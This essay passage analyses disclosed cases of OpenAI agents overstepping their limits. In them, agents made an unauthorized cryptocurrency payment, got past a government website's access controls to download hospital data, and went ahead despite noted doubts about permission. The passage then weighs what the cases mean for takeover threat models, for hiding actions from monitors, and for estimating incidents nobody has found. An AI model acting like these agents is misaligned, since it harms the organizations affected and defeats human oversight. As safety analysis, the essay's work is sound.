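OpenAI took much longer to notice some other cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company had listed 19 incidents by mid-October. Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It added four June incidents that week, three of which it had learned of only in August or September. In one, an agent made an unauthorized payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found. In another, an agent bypassed a government website's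 access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. An automated grader marked some of that agent's answers correct, so training may have rewarded the behaviour it should have discouraged.

The number of people affected also took time to emerge. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI was still reviewing how its agents had used the internet. By early October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). OpenAI had noticed some early signs before July, but said in a statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

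Whether a delay in finding failures matters depends on how long the plan takes. If investigators have a 20 per cent chance each month of finding a past failure, they will find about 5 per cent of failures within a week and 93 per cent within a year. A break-in that takes days could succeed long before anyone understands the earlier attempts. A plan that needs years of factory work would give investigators far more time, so Sokolsky's argument about slow construction still matters even if 30 years is an overestimate.

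These incidents support parts of both sides' arguments. The agents needed many real attempts, which fits Sokolsky's view that capable systems can't succeed by thinking alone. But the attempts took weeks rather than decades, and people missed or misunderstood many of them. The agents were working with software, where they could retry quickly and didn't need people to do physical work for them.

The incidents are only weak evidence about deliberate takeover plans. The agents were pursuing tasks OpenAI had given them, and the company had turned off some safeguards for the hacking tests. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests the agents were trying to gain power over people or following a plan that would take years. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* interprets earlier disclosures by the company as showing an early form of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different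 goals to lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gaining access to more resources. That would be worrying in a more capable system, but an agent that breaks rules to finish a task doesn't necessarily have any aim beyond the task.

These cases also don't show how well an agent could hide what it was doing. The agents left readable notes, and some wrote down doubts about whether they had permission, then went ahead. Those records helped OpenAI reconstruct what had happened. A system trying to conceal a long plan would presumably leave fewer. But companies that know what to look for may notice more, and OpenAI says it has extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and testing.

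Lists of known incidents can't show what share of failures people notice, because they leave out the failures nobody found. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public sources, most of which its compilers believe happened in ordinary use. Twenty-one of the 24 come from documents Anthropic published about its models, and 3 come from OpenAI. Anthropic's models may misbehave more often, or the company may look harder for failures and publish more of them.

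A company could estimate the total number of incidents, including those nobody has found, by having two teams review the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so if the teams' searches are independent, its 15 are probably about half of the total. That gives an estimate of 30 incidents, of which the teams have found 25. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same incidents, as they might if an agent had hidden them.
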